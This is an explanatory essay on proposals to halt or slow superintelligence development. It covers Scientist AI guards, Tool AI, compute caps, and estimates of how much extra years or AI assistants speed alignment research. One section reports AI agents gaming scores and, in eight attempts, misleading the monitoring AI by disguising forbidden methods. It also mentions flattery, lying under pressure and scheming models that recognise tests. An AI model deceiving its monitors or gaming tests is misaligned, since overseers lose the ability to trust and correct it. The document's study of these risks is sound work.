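Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the central component as a "Predictor", which its developers never train to please users or act in the world. LawZero has also published a formal safety case for the design, arguing that the honesty that makes the predictions accurate also makes deception extremely unlikely, so developers don't have to trade accuracy for safety.

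This argument is about what the training method should produce. Buyers of a guard would also want to know how many harmful actions it stops and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake, and they can learn this only from measurements on a working system.

The organisation's first product would be more modest than Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guard that companies could attach to their existing models. One LawZero employee said the work might lead to a completely new model to rival ChatGPT and Claude. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Much of that training and evaluation was therefore still to come in the second half of 2026.

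### Turning a predictor into an agent

Critics point out that a short program could give a predictor the goals and the power to act that its designers left out. The program would prompt the predictor for the next step someone pursuing a certain goal would take, carry out that step, feed back the result and repeat. If the predictor were better than people at planning, the combination would be a superhuman agent.

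Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer too likely to cause harm. That could work for a service that its owner controls, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the second copy. They accept that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. Scientist AI could therefore make an accidental loss of control less likely, while doing much less to stop someone who wanted to build a dangerous agent.

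They also do not rule out building agents in the longer term. They would use Scientist AI to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, and they think the world might need one to defend itself against a rogue AI. They suggest that the best starting point for such an agent might be a Scientist AI that developers deliberately put in a loop, with its guards attached.

### Tools in place of AGI

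Aguirre (2025), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should prevent anyone from building AGI. He defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to encourage what he calls Tool AI instead, which can be very capable but lacks at least one of the three properties. For example, a protein-folding program is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive.

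Governments would enforce the rule mainly by capping the computing power used to train and run AI, partly so that no system could operate too fast for people to oversee. Security features in the chips could help enforce the caps. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.

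A regulator enforcing this rule would have to decide how much autonomy is too much. Companies now sell general-purpose agents that work on their own for hours, so a strict threshold might forbid products that people already use. Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to add. A general and highly intelligent system that only answers questions would count as a tool until someone ran it in a loop that let it act on its own. Limits on generality and intelligence are harder to get around, because those properties usually come from large training runs, which inspectors can find. Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run AI would also help, since an agent that works for hours uses far more of it than a chatbot that answers a question.

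Many people would still prefer an agent. A company whose AI can complete a project overnight has an advantage over one whose staff must approve every step, and armies have even more reason to want fast decisions. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours more autonomous systems and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope safer AI would make coordination easier, because governments could restrict agents without giving up most of the benefits of AI. Aguirre argues that the advantage is partly an illusion, since AGI would take power from the people who built it. A government worried about losing control of superintelligence would find this persuasive, but a company that only wants a slightly more independent assistant would have less reason to.

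### What researchers could build during a halt

None of these proposals sets a date for ending a halt. Dalrymple's and Bengio's groups both recommend working on quick and ambitious methods at the same time, so that the best available protection is ready whenever people need it. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems only once people had the scientific understanding and institutions to manage them. He has also argued that some kinds of AI should never be built.

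Work on proofs could easily continue under a halt like the one MIRI proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues would train AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learned little about the outside world. They would also use a more general model to translate existing mathematics into formal language, and current models can already help with this. Most narrow tools would be unaffected, since MIRI's draft explicitly allows medical and industrial AI.

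Scientist AI would be harder to accommodate during a halt. The first version of the guard would be an existing model with some further training, and MIRI's draft allows up to 10²³ operations for that training. During a halt, the guard would only have to keep up with agents that were no longer improving. But the full Scientist AI would need training from scratch, and its designers expect it to become more accurate and safer as they use more computing power. They hope it would need less real data than today's models because its world model could generate practice examples, but generating and learning from those examples would also take computing power. If it needed about as much as DeepSeek-R1, it would use about four times what MIRI's draft allows for training from scratch.

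The draft's restrictions on research could also apply, because a better way to train a general predictor is also a better way to train the core of an agent. Governments could make an exception for a single guarded project or allow the work in steps under a controlled slowdown. Either way, they would have to keep the finished model secure, because a thief could turn it into an agent with very little extra work.

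Even if all of this succeeded, governments couldn't simply lift the halt. Provably safe systems and tools could do a lot of useful work, but they wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent. Governments would have to keep the ban on such agents for as long as people could build them and nobody knew how to make them safe.

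## A halt with no planned return

People may never learn how to make a powerful agent safe, in which case a ban on such agents would have no natural end. Some people want a halt anyway. They may value the extra years for their own sake, believe that nobody should ever build superintelligence, or want to stop now and let people who will know more decide what to do next. Campaigners often give these reasons together.

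### Extra years of life

According to the survival argument, the years of life a halt adds can justify it without a plan for using them. If superintelligence would kill everyone whenever someone built it, a ten-year halt would give more than eight billion people up to ten more years each, even if researchers learned nothing in that time. Similarly, doctors often prescribe a treatment that can't cure a patient but may add a few good years, and nobody asks the patient for a plan to justify those years.

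Holly Elmore, an American campaigner who organises protests against AI companies, wrote in an email that campaigners like her mostly want a long pause. Alignment research might succeed in that time, or governments might bring in effective rules. If neither happened, the pause would be a period "during which we don't die if alignment isn't going to be possible". Scott Alexander published the email in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI.

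On this view, even a short halt is worth having. Five years would be almost useless for raising a generation of enhanced researchers, but people would still have five more years of life. The same reasoning applies if every agreement eventually breaks down, as Kokotajlo's team predicts in arguing against a full stop.

The argument does depend on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a halt of *T* years leaves unchanged the probability *p* that superintelligence kills everyone, and suppose that people who survive its arrival live about as long as they would have without it. Then, for anyone young enough to outlive the halt,

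expected years of life gained ≈ *p* × *T*

A 30-year halt gains such a person 27 years if *p* is 90%, but only 3 years if it is 10%. Someone who believes the lower figure and hopes that superintelligence will cure diseases could reasonably decide not to wait. The survival argument is therefore strongest for pessimists. Anyone else would want the halt to lower the risk as well, and so would need some idea of how to use the time.

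A long halt also leaves people exposed to other dangers. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. A 50% risk spread evenly over a century is about 19% over 30 years, close to his figure for AI. This comparison overstates the danger of a halt lasting a few decades, because his 50% includes poverty and bad government as well as extinction, and he expected these troubles to take a few generations to become critical.

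Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) similarly objects that holding back AI might deprive people of tools against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. This is a good argument against banning AI in general. It is weaker against a halt like MIRI's, which would allow medical and scientific AI, unless only a superintelligence can solve some of these problems.

### Systems that nobody should build

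Refusal is a stronger position, because someone who holds it would object to superintelligence no matter how much time a halt had bought. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Stop AI, an American protest group, also wants a permanent ban.

Aguirre gives the fullest reasons. He argues that people can't control something they can neither understand nor predict, and that superintelligent AI would be too fast and too complex for them. He adds that solving alignment would leave many of the dangers in place. For example, a few companies could absorb most of the economy, and a major power might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. He also objects to a superintelligence that treats people well, because the future would belong to the AI and people would live on whatever terms it chose.

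The claim that control is impossible is an unproven judgment. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, accepts that methods which probably work may still be better than nothing, according to Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. But a superintelligence would have to remain safe for as long as it existed. A 1% chance of losing control each year would add up to a 63% chance within a century, and even 0.1% a year would add up to nearly 10%. These figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant, but if a system behaved well for decades, people might have good reason to think the risk had fallen.

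The other reason for refusal is that people don't want to be replaced. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* frames the question as whether anyone should build superintelligence, and notes that AI's achievements in medicine, science and education did not require it. Some people building AI share part of this view. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wasn't asking for a halt, and he thinks the industry can change course while it keeps building. But his objection applies to Plan A, which ends with a handover.

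This reason for refusing doesn't depend on control being impossible, but it is less permanent, because people can change their minds. Aguirre would accept a later decision to build more powerful systems if humanity as a whole made it deliberately. So in practice he wants a halt with no end date and no expectation that it should end.

He also recognizes how much a halt depends on governments continuing to agree. He points out that armies could probably have created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but have not. That restraint was voluntary, and he concedes that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they badly wanted have a poor record.

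### Stop first and decide later

Most campaign writing takes neither position. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, meaning an alarming but survivable accident. In a column for the British radio station LBC the same month, he called for national bans, agreements between countries and "credible deterrence", but did not say what should follow. ControlAI's own plan ends with people developing powerful AI under human control, but he leaves this out when he addresses the public.

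Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told Canadian parliamentarians that the most important thing was to "fully arrest" the development of dangerous superintelligent AI, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Hunt, a Labour peer, asks the British government in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026) to lead efforts towards an international agreement, and he wants the prohibition to last for the foreseeable future.

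There is a good case for this silence. People who halt AI development can start it again, but they probably can't undo a superintelligence that has escaped control. Whoever makes the decision in 2050 will know more about AI than anyone does now, and may have options that nobody has thought of yet. A campaign that doesn't say what should follow the halt can also recruit people who would never agree on that. Someone who wants to enhance human intelligence and someone who wants to ban genetic engineering could support the same treaty. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that no state has an interest in anybody building a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty, a point that governments could accept even if they agreed about nothing else.

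But some choices can't wait, because leaving them to later governments would decide them by default. A government that might want enhanced researchers in 2060 would have to fund the biology now, and one that wanted to develop Scientist AI during the halt would have to write an exception into the treaty.

In June, Miotti wrote in Persuasion that better methods and smaller, more efficient chips might make the resources needed to build superintelligence too small to monitor, possibly within a few years. He offers this as a reason to act before that happens. It is also a reason to ask what the halt is for. A strict halt would slow both trends but might not stop them, so the people who are supposed to decide later may not have long to do it.

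### Why Yudkowsky and Soares reject a permanent halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want a stricter halt than most of these campaigners do, but they argue in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a halt can't last forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, given enough time, either researchers will find much cheaper ways to build AI or someone will get around the ban. Even research meant to make AI safe could shorten a halt. Scientists who studied existing language models might eventually learn to design an AI deliberately. Long before then, Yudkowsky and Soares think, these scientists would understand enough to build much more efficient AIs but not enough to align them.

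They think a halt could last indefinitely only under draconian control of what people think and do. They would reject a permanent halt even if it didn't require such control, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. They don't think humanity has to choose between racing ahead and staying on one planet forever.

This answer is strongest against a permanent ban. Supporters of such a ban could reply that governments keep laws against murder even though people break them, but one successful breach of this ban might kill everyone. The answer barely weakens the survival argument, since Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a temporary halt gives people more years. Their main disagreement with people who want to decide later is about urgency. They want the time used from the beginning, above all to make people more intelligent, because they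 expect the time to run out.

### The fear that a halt would never end

Other critics worry that a halt would last too long. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law, with no fixed end date, and delay it by more than ten years.

Barnett thought a temporary halt would probably last longer than intended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany introduced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. With AI, the usual reasons for extending a ban would be stronger. No test can easily prove that an AI is safe if the fear is that it hides its intentions. People worried about their jobs might defend the ban long after the safety question had changed. The longer the ban lasted, the more dangerous the overhang would make lifting it look, so governments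 might keep renewing it.

In 2025, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it, according to Marketing AI Institute. He concluded that the world would need an approved institution to build it. He thought this might be the worst way to do it, because it would give governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. The proposals for a joint laboratory accept his reasoning that such an institution would be needed, but not his objection to it.

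The worry assumes that delay does harm, because AI could bring great wealth and cures for many diseases. How much harm depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once calculated that, for someone who counts all future generations equally, a delay of ten million years would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because one per cent of a billion-year future is ten million years. On that reckoning, almost any temporary halt would sacrifice little, but a permanent one could be nearly as bad as extinction. In a recent paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks at the question from the point of view of people alive today and warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The survival argument also counts only people alive today, so its supporters can't ignore what those people would lose by waiting.

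Barnett's other fear was that only a world government could sustain a long halt. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although most would gain from doing so, and a country that broke an AI halt could gain far more than a tax haven does. As training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor ordinary researchers and computers. He quoted Bostrom's scenario in which everyone must wear a collar with cameras and microphones that officials can check. He thought the habits of such a regime might outlast the halt, as the political culture of East Germany outlasted communism. Over centuries people might come to see a world without new technology as natural, though he didn't find that outcome particularly plausible.

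One critic commented on Barnett's essay that people and governments would almost certainly give up the halt before they accepted a global tyranny. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that governments have grown for two centuries. These facts show that tyranny is common, but not that governments would create a worldwide one to enforce an AI treaty. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also called the fear of a world dictatorship silly, because when global treaties fail, it is usually because countries don't sign them or don't carry them out. He expected voters to stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops.

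If a halt is as hard to enforce as Barnett argues, it will probably end on its own, sooner than many of its supporters want. It could last indefinitely only if governments became much more oppressive or AI progress slowed almost to nothing.

Some of his critics took the second possibility seriously. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, argues that strict rules can stop one industry while the rest of society goes on developing. His example is American nuclear power, in which no plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, while economic growth and innovation continued in other industries. Alexander gave the example of housing in California, where he said regulators had effectively banned construction without a police state. Barnett replied that those bans could tolerate exceptions, whereas banning AI in the United States doesn't help if someone can train it in Switzerland.

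Alexander granted that a pause could last decades if hardware and methods improved so slowly that dangerous AI never became cheap enough for everyone, and he thought this more likely than a global police state. David Manheim, a researcher who proposed a pause that would last until governments had a regulator in place, came away from the debate convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he still didn't believe that governments would keep a policy indefinitely after everyone had agreed it was no longer relevant.

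## How much extra years add to alignment research

Apart from people who want a halt only for the extra years of life, most advocates expect the time to produce a solution to alignment, so they need to know what researchers would do with it. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. How much each extra year would help depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows, and on what researchers have to work with during the halt, which the treaty's terms would largely determine.

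### What a halt adds and what it freezes

Alignment researchers need time, colleagues, computing power and capable AI models. They study the models and increasingly use them as assistants.

Some research has to happen in sequence because each question depends on the answer to the last one, so adding people doesn't speed it up. Suppose a project would take one team ten years, and a fifth of the work is sequential. Ten times as many people could divide up the rest and finish in about 2.8 years, but no number of people could finish in less than two. Benson-Tilsen thinks most alignment research is sequential. AIs that think faster than people might shorten the sequential work too.

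A halt might also bring more people into alignment research, since engineers who could no longer train larger models would be free to work on safety. But AI companies fund much of today's alignment research and might fund less if they had no new models to sell. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, calls human alignment researchers too scarce and slow. He argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that if the problem is hard, a plan that relied on them would need a very long halt.

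Computing power would be less of a problem for alignment research, because MIRI's draft keeps existing chips running. The draft's limits on research could do more harm, because safety work sometimes produces methods that make general AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments, partly as a contribution to safety. OpenAI later used this method to turn its language models into ChatGPT.

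| What researchers need | Halt on MIRI's terms | Slowdown like Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Years of work in sequence | As many as the halt lasts | About ten |
| People | Perhaps more, with some methods off limits | More, with AIs doing much of the work |
| Computing power | Existing chips, with a cap on each training run | Grows every year |
| Models to study | Frozen at present ability | Stronger ones, in steps |
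| AI assistants | Frozen at present ability | Up to the level of the best human experts |

### A problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how many years of research alignment needs, but calculations can account for that uncertainty. The method comes from Cotton-Barratt's 2014 Oxford lecture *Prioritising under uncertainty* and his essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considers problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values.

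Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem needs a fixed amount of work and that doing less than that achieves nothing. Since nobody knows the amount, he spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If *x* is the least work that could plausibly be enough and *y* is the most, then

chance of success after *z* years = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

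Suppose that alignment needs between 1 and 100 years of research at today's pace, and that each doubling of research time within that range adds the same amount, about 15 percentage points, to the chance of success. The chance is then 15% after 2 years, 50% after 10 and 74% after 30. Going from 2 to 4 years adds as much as going from 20 to 40. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that Plan A would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In this model, that raises the chance of success from zero to 50%.

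Under the model, if ten years of a halt had passed without a solution, the chance of finding one in the next year would be about 4%. After thirty years without one, it would be about 3%. A government would have to defend the halt each year on those odds, although it might already have delivered most of its total benefit.

The range of 1 to 100 years is a guess, and a fairly confident one. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people are very uncertain about a problem if they would put no more than 30% on the answer lying within any given factor of ten. This range puts 50% on the first ten years. To count as very uncertain by his standard, it would have to run from 1 to about 2,200 years, and the chance of success would drop to 30% within ten years and 44% within thirty. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similarly wide spread in 2023. He thought alignment might be anything from trivial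 to impossible, and gave extra weight to difficulties between those of the steam engine and the Apollo programme.

The formula weights all research years equally, but a halt would change their quality. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the range of 1 to 100 years.

| Years | Today's pace throughout | Pace falls to a tenth after year 5, for lack of stronger models | Even odds that present researchers can't solve it at all | AI assistants triple the pace |
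|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 8% | 39% |
| 5 | 35% | 35% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 25% | 74% |
| 30 | 74% | 44% | 37% | 98% |

If researchers run out of things to learn from existing models after five years, the next 25 years add only nine points. This is the main worry of people who want AI to keep improving. The third column of figures is the chance of success multiplied by the probability that the problem can be solved, a rule Cotton-Barratt gave a reader who asked about problems that might be impossible. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives teleportation as an example of a problem that the laws of physics might rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares make the narrower claim that alignment is beyond present researchers but not smarter ones.

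Years of alignment research without success would be evidence that present researchers cannot solve the problem. Someone who began by giving them a 50% chance should lower that estimate to one in three after ten years of failure, and to about one in five after thirty. But waiting for that evidence before starting on human enhancement would use up the time enhanced children need to grow up.

The last column of the table uses Greenblatt's guess that AI might triple the pace of safety research during one period of AI development. In this model, tripling the pace has the same effect as tripling the years, so ten years with that speedup equal thirty without it. The four assumptions give results between 25% and 74% for the same ten years. Evidence about the pace of research would therefore help a government plan a halt at least as much as a better estimate of how long the halt could last.

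### AI researchers at work on ten failures

Anthropic's researchers have begun to measure what AI can do for alignment research. In the largest test, published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to correct in models. These included flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, obeying disguised harmful requests, lying under pressure and answering confidently without knowing the answer.

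For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to retrain a small AI model, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. They shared their scores and code, then tried again.

The score was the fraction of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that retraining closed, combined over three to five standard tests. A method that brought no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also hid one test for each failure from the agents, and had another AI try to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

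The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best-scoring methods beat the original model on every hidden test and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written about one of the failures. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, and the human researchers closed 20%.

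This comparison favors the AI more than it appears to. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't improve an idea after seeing its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and Chen and colleagues reported the best. They acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The unequal conditions do less to explain the difference in cost, which was about $4 an hour for an AI researcher and $150 for a human one. Starting the agents from a human's idea made no measurable difference.

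The check that the models had kept their other abilities was also too weak to detect some sizable losses. On a test of following precise instructions, the retrained models did worse in all ten cases, and in five of them they lost between 9.5 and 12 points. These losses passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness.

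Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent ran the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that checked its plans, for example by describing a forbidden method as something harmless. None of the methods they reported came from these cheats, but they say the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

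Two earlier tests support the same conclusion. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes an April 2026 test in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weaker AI can train a stronger one. The goal was for the stronger AI to do as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers closed 23% of the gap to that level in seven days, and the AIs closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces flattery, political bias and compliance with one type of disguised harmful request, with very little human help.

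These results are encouraging for a full halt as well as for a slowdown. The AI systems that did the research in all three tests already exist, so a halt that began in 2026 would freeze AI assistants at a level where they can already do this kind of work. MIRI's draft would let people keep using them. Each attempt in the August study used at most a few times 10¹⁸ operations, tens of thousands of times less than the draft allows for retraining a finished model.

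### What the tests leave open about smarter systems

Chen and colleagues chose failures with published tests because the agents needed a score to improve, so everyone involved knew what a good answer looked like. They warn that the results may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors or how to find out what a model privately believes. Advocates of a halt most want the extra time for progress on those problems.

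The models in the main study were also far weaker than the AIs that corrected them. They had between two and seven billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in today's leading models. A superintelligence would be more capable than the AIs correcting it. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early, partly trained version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. That is a striking result for so little work, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, two points apart on an index where both score more than 150.

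A method that taught a scheming model to recognise tests would score as highly as one that made it honest. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements last through extended further training on other tasks. They also note that some dangerous failures may have no test yet, because weaker models barely show them.

Stronger models may also make feedback slower. An agent can try hundreds of methods if each trial takes half an hour. But if a failure appears only after an AI has worked on its own for days, each trial takes days, and alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is quicker. AI assistants might triple the pace of research on today's failures but barely speed up research on the failures that matter most.

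Tests have already missed serious problems outside the laboratory. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models said that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour concerned. In another study, it found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This finding matters more for Plan A than for a full halt, because Plan A relies on very large numbers of AIs working together.

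### Larsen's objection to banning research

Larsen argued against MIRI's research restrictions in an online discussion of its draft. He agreed that a halt might have to last for decades but not that it must. If alignment turns out to be solvable sooner, he said, speeding up alignment research in the meantime could matter a great deal, and a ban on AI research would slow it down. He said researchers need more than time, and listed smarter AIs to assist them and to experiment on, computing power, money and talent. He asked MIRI's researchers how much they valued an extra year without better AIs compared with an extra year with them.

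He would therefore use methods such as control evaluations to work out which research is safe, then do alignment work on the most capable models that pass. His other reason is that such agreements often broke down in war games his group ran.

MIRI's defenders answered that a halt need not stop useful experiments. If a government's safety researchers were stuck for lack of computing power, they could ask the treaty's technical body for more, and independent experts could check whether they needed it. The defenders also saw no reason why governments would have to rush once a halt ended. After 30 years of extra research, governments could still raise AI's abilities as slowly as Plan A does. The defenders also think that AIs able to do the hard research would already be dangerous.

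Larsen replied that a body that began approving more capable AI would have arrived at Plan A anyway. He thought only a very strong belief that current methods are doomed would justify giving up Plan A. He considered the most important question to be how the chance of success rises with the number of years, and his team was trying to survey the researchers it most respects about this. The team doesn't appear to have released any results, so each side is relying on its own guess.

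In the simple model, the choice between a slowdown and a halt depends heavily on the guess about how much AI assistants would speed up research. If they tripled the pace, a ten-year slowdown would have a 74% chance of success, compared with 50% for a ten-year halt at today's pace. The slowdown would be the better choice unless building the stronger assistants carried more than about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. If the assistants raised the pace by only half, the slowdown's chance would be 59%, and a 15% risk of catastrophe would cancel its advantage. A thirty-year halt would also reach 74% without that risk, but only if governments kept it in place the whole time and research didn't stall.

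Larsen's objection is stronger against the research restrictions than against the cap on training. Governments could keep the cap and still allow most experiments on existing models, perhaps with a generous list of permitted methods. Nobody yet knows where to draw the line, and MIRI's researchers have said they don't have good answers about the details.

### When a pause is worth most

Many people who favour a slowdown would wait to pause until just before AI becomes dangerous. They reason that a pause can last only so long, because a company will lose its lead or a treaty will fail. If researchers have only a few years, they should spend them when the models they study most resemble the dangerous ones and their AI assistants are most useful. Greenblatt and Larsen apply this reasoning to a single company, recommending that it stop once its AIs could take over the research. Politicians may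 also be more willing to act by then, because AI will have changed more people's lives.

The plan requires knowing when to stop, though, and no one knows at what level of ability AI becomes dangerous. Companies have been surprised by their own models after testing them. A government would lose some of the benefit of better assistants if it stopped a year too early, but it might lose everything if it stopped a year too late. Stopping early also has an advantage unrelated to alignment. Carlsmith points out that as AI spreads, more people may become able to make biological weapons, which would make a later pause more dangerous.

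The first years of any pause bring the most progress because researchers solve the easiest problems first. In the model, the second year adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth less than one. A pause also has downsides, so at some point another year is no longer worth it.

Carlsmith estimates when further delay stops being worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Assuming safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

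If building superintelligence without a solution would kill everyone, the model's gains can be treated as reductions in risk. They stay above 0.75 percentage points a year until about year 29, so people alive today would gain from waiting almost that long. Bostrom, who considers only people alive today, uses a yearly risk of death of 2.5%, which assumes that an average person has 40 years left. At that rate, the model would favour waiting less than nine years. Bostrom's own analysis favours waiting a few years at most, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. He reaches that result even for a starting risk of 99%, because his argument depends on how fast the risk falls.

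Counting future generations changes the answer, because the gains stay above 0.1 points a year for the whole century the model covers. If research slowed to a tenth of its pace after five years, each further year would add at most about 0.4 points, which is too little for the present generation by Carlsmith's figure but enough for someone who gives most weight to humanity's long future.

Carlsmith wants developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of AI ability, so that they pause wherever problems appear instead of pausing once for a long time and then racing again. He disagrees with campaigners who would drop technical alignment work to concentrate on a ban, because that work is decisive in some realistic futures, with or without a halt. He considers automated alignment research a better bet than human enhancement, which he thinks would take more than a decade. He concedes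 that international limits might be impossible to sustain for decades. But he expects that a large group of countries could hold AI back for at least a few years by controlling computing power, and he thinks those years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

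## How long a cap on computing power can hold

A halt gives researchers time only for as long as its limits work. MIRI's proposed cap would stay at 10²⁴ operations, but algorithmic progress would let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations every year.

Some of the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times what the cap allows. If a halt froze AI at that level, anyone who trained a new model under the cap would at first get something much weaker than the models people already had. That margin would be gone once methods had become 500 times more efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of *r* each year,

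years until the margin is gone = log(500) / log(*r*)

The last column of the table shows when a single H100 could train such a model in a year, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their own calculations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*r*) | Years until a run within the cap is enough | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
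| 60 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The size of the starting gap matters less than the rate. If the frontier were ten times further ahead, the margin would last two years longer at a rate of 3x per year, but only ten months longer at 16x per year.

Governments could lower the cap as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, though, governments would have to cut the cap to 10²² operations after about four years to keep the same margin, and MIRI's draft requires no approval for anything below that level. They would also have to cut the largest cluster that people may keep unmonitored from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years.

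Developers might also shrink the margin without better training methods, because a model can often do better if it uses more computing power after training to work longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that checks on how people run models become more important as developers get better at substituting this kind of computing power for training. If the substitution let them reach a given ability with a hundredth of the training, the margin would be only fivefold and would last about 18 months at a rate of 3.

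### Why estimates of the rate differ

The most cited figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so on this study alone the margin could last from 3.4 to 10.7 years.

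*The Closing Window* (2026), by MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, lists a much wider range of estimates, from 3 to 60 times a year. The highest came from MIRI's own technical governance team in December 2025.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Researchers have to decide when two models are equally capable, then find several such models whose training they know about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also from Epoch AI, drew a trend for a level of ability if at least three models met its conditions. A trend based on three models can change a lot if the data for one of them is wrong.

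Catching up may also be easier than advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that trails the leader and learns partly from the leader's work. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so it takes longer to catch up than its early speed suggests. Developers working under a cap would similarly learn from the frozen frontier. They might close most of the 500-fold gap quickly, then slow down once they had to make their own discoveries.

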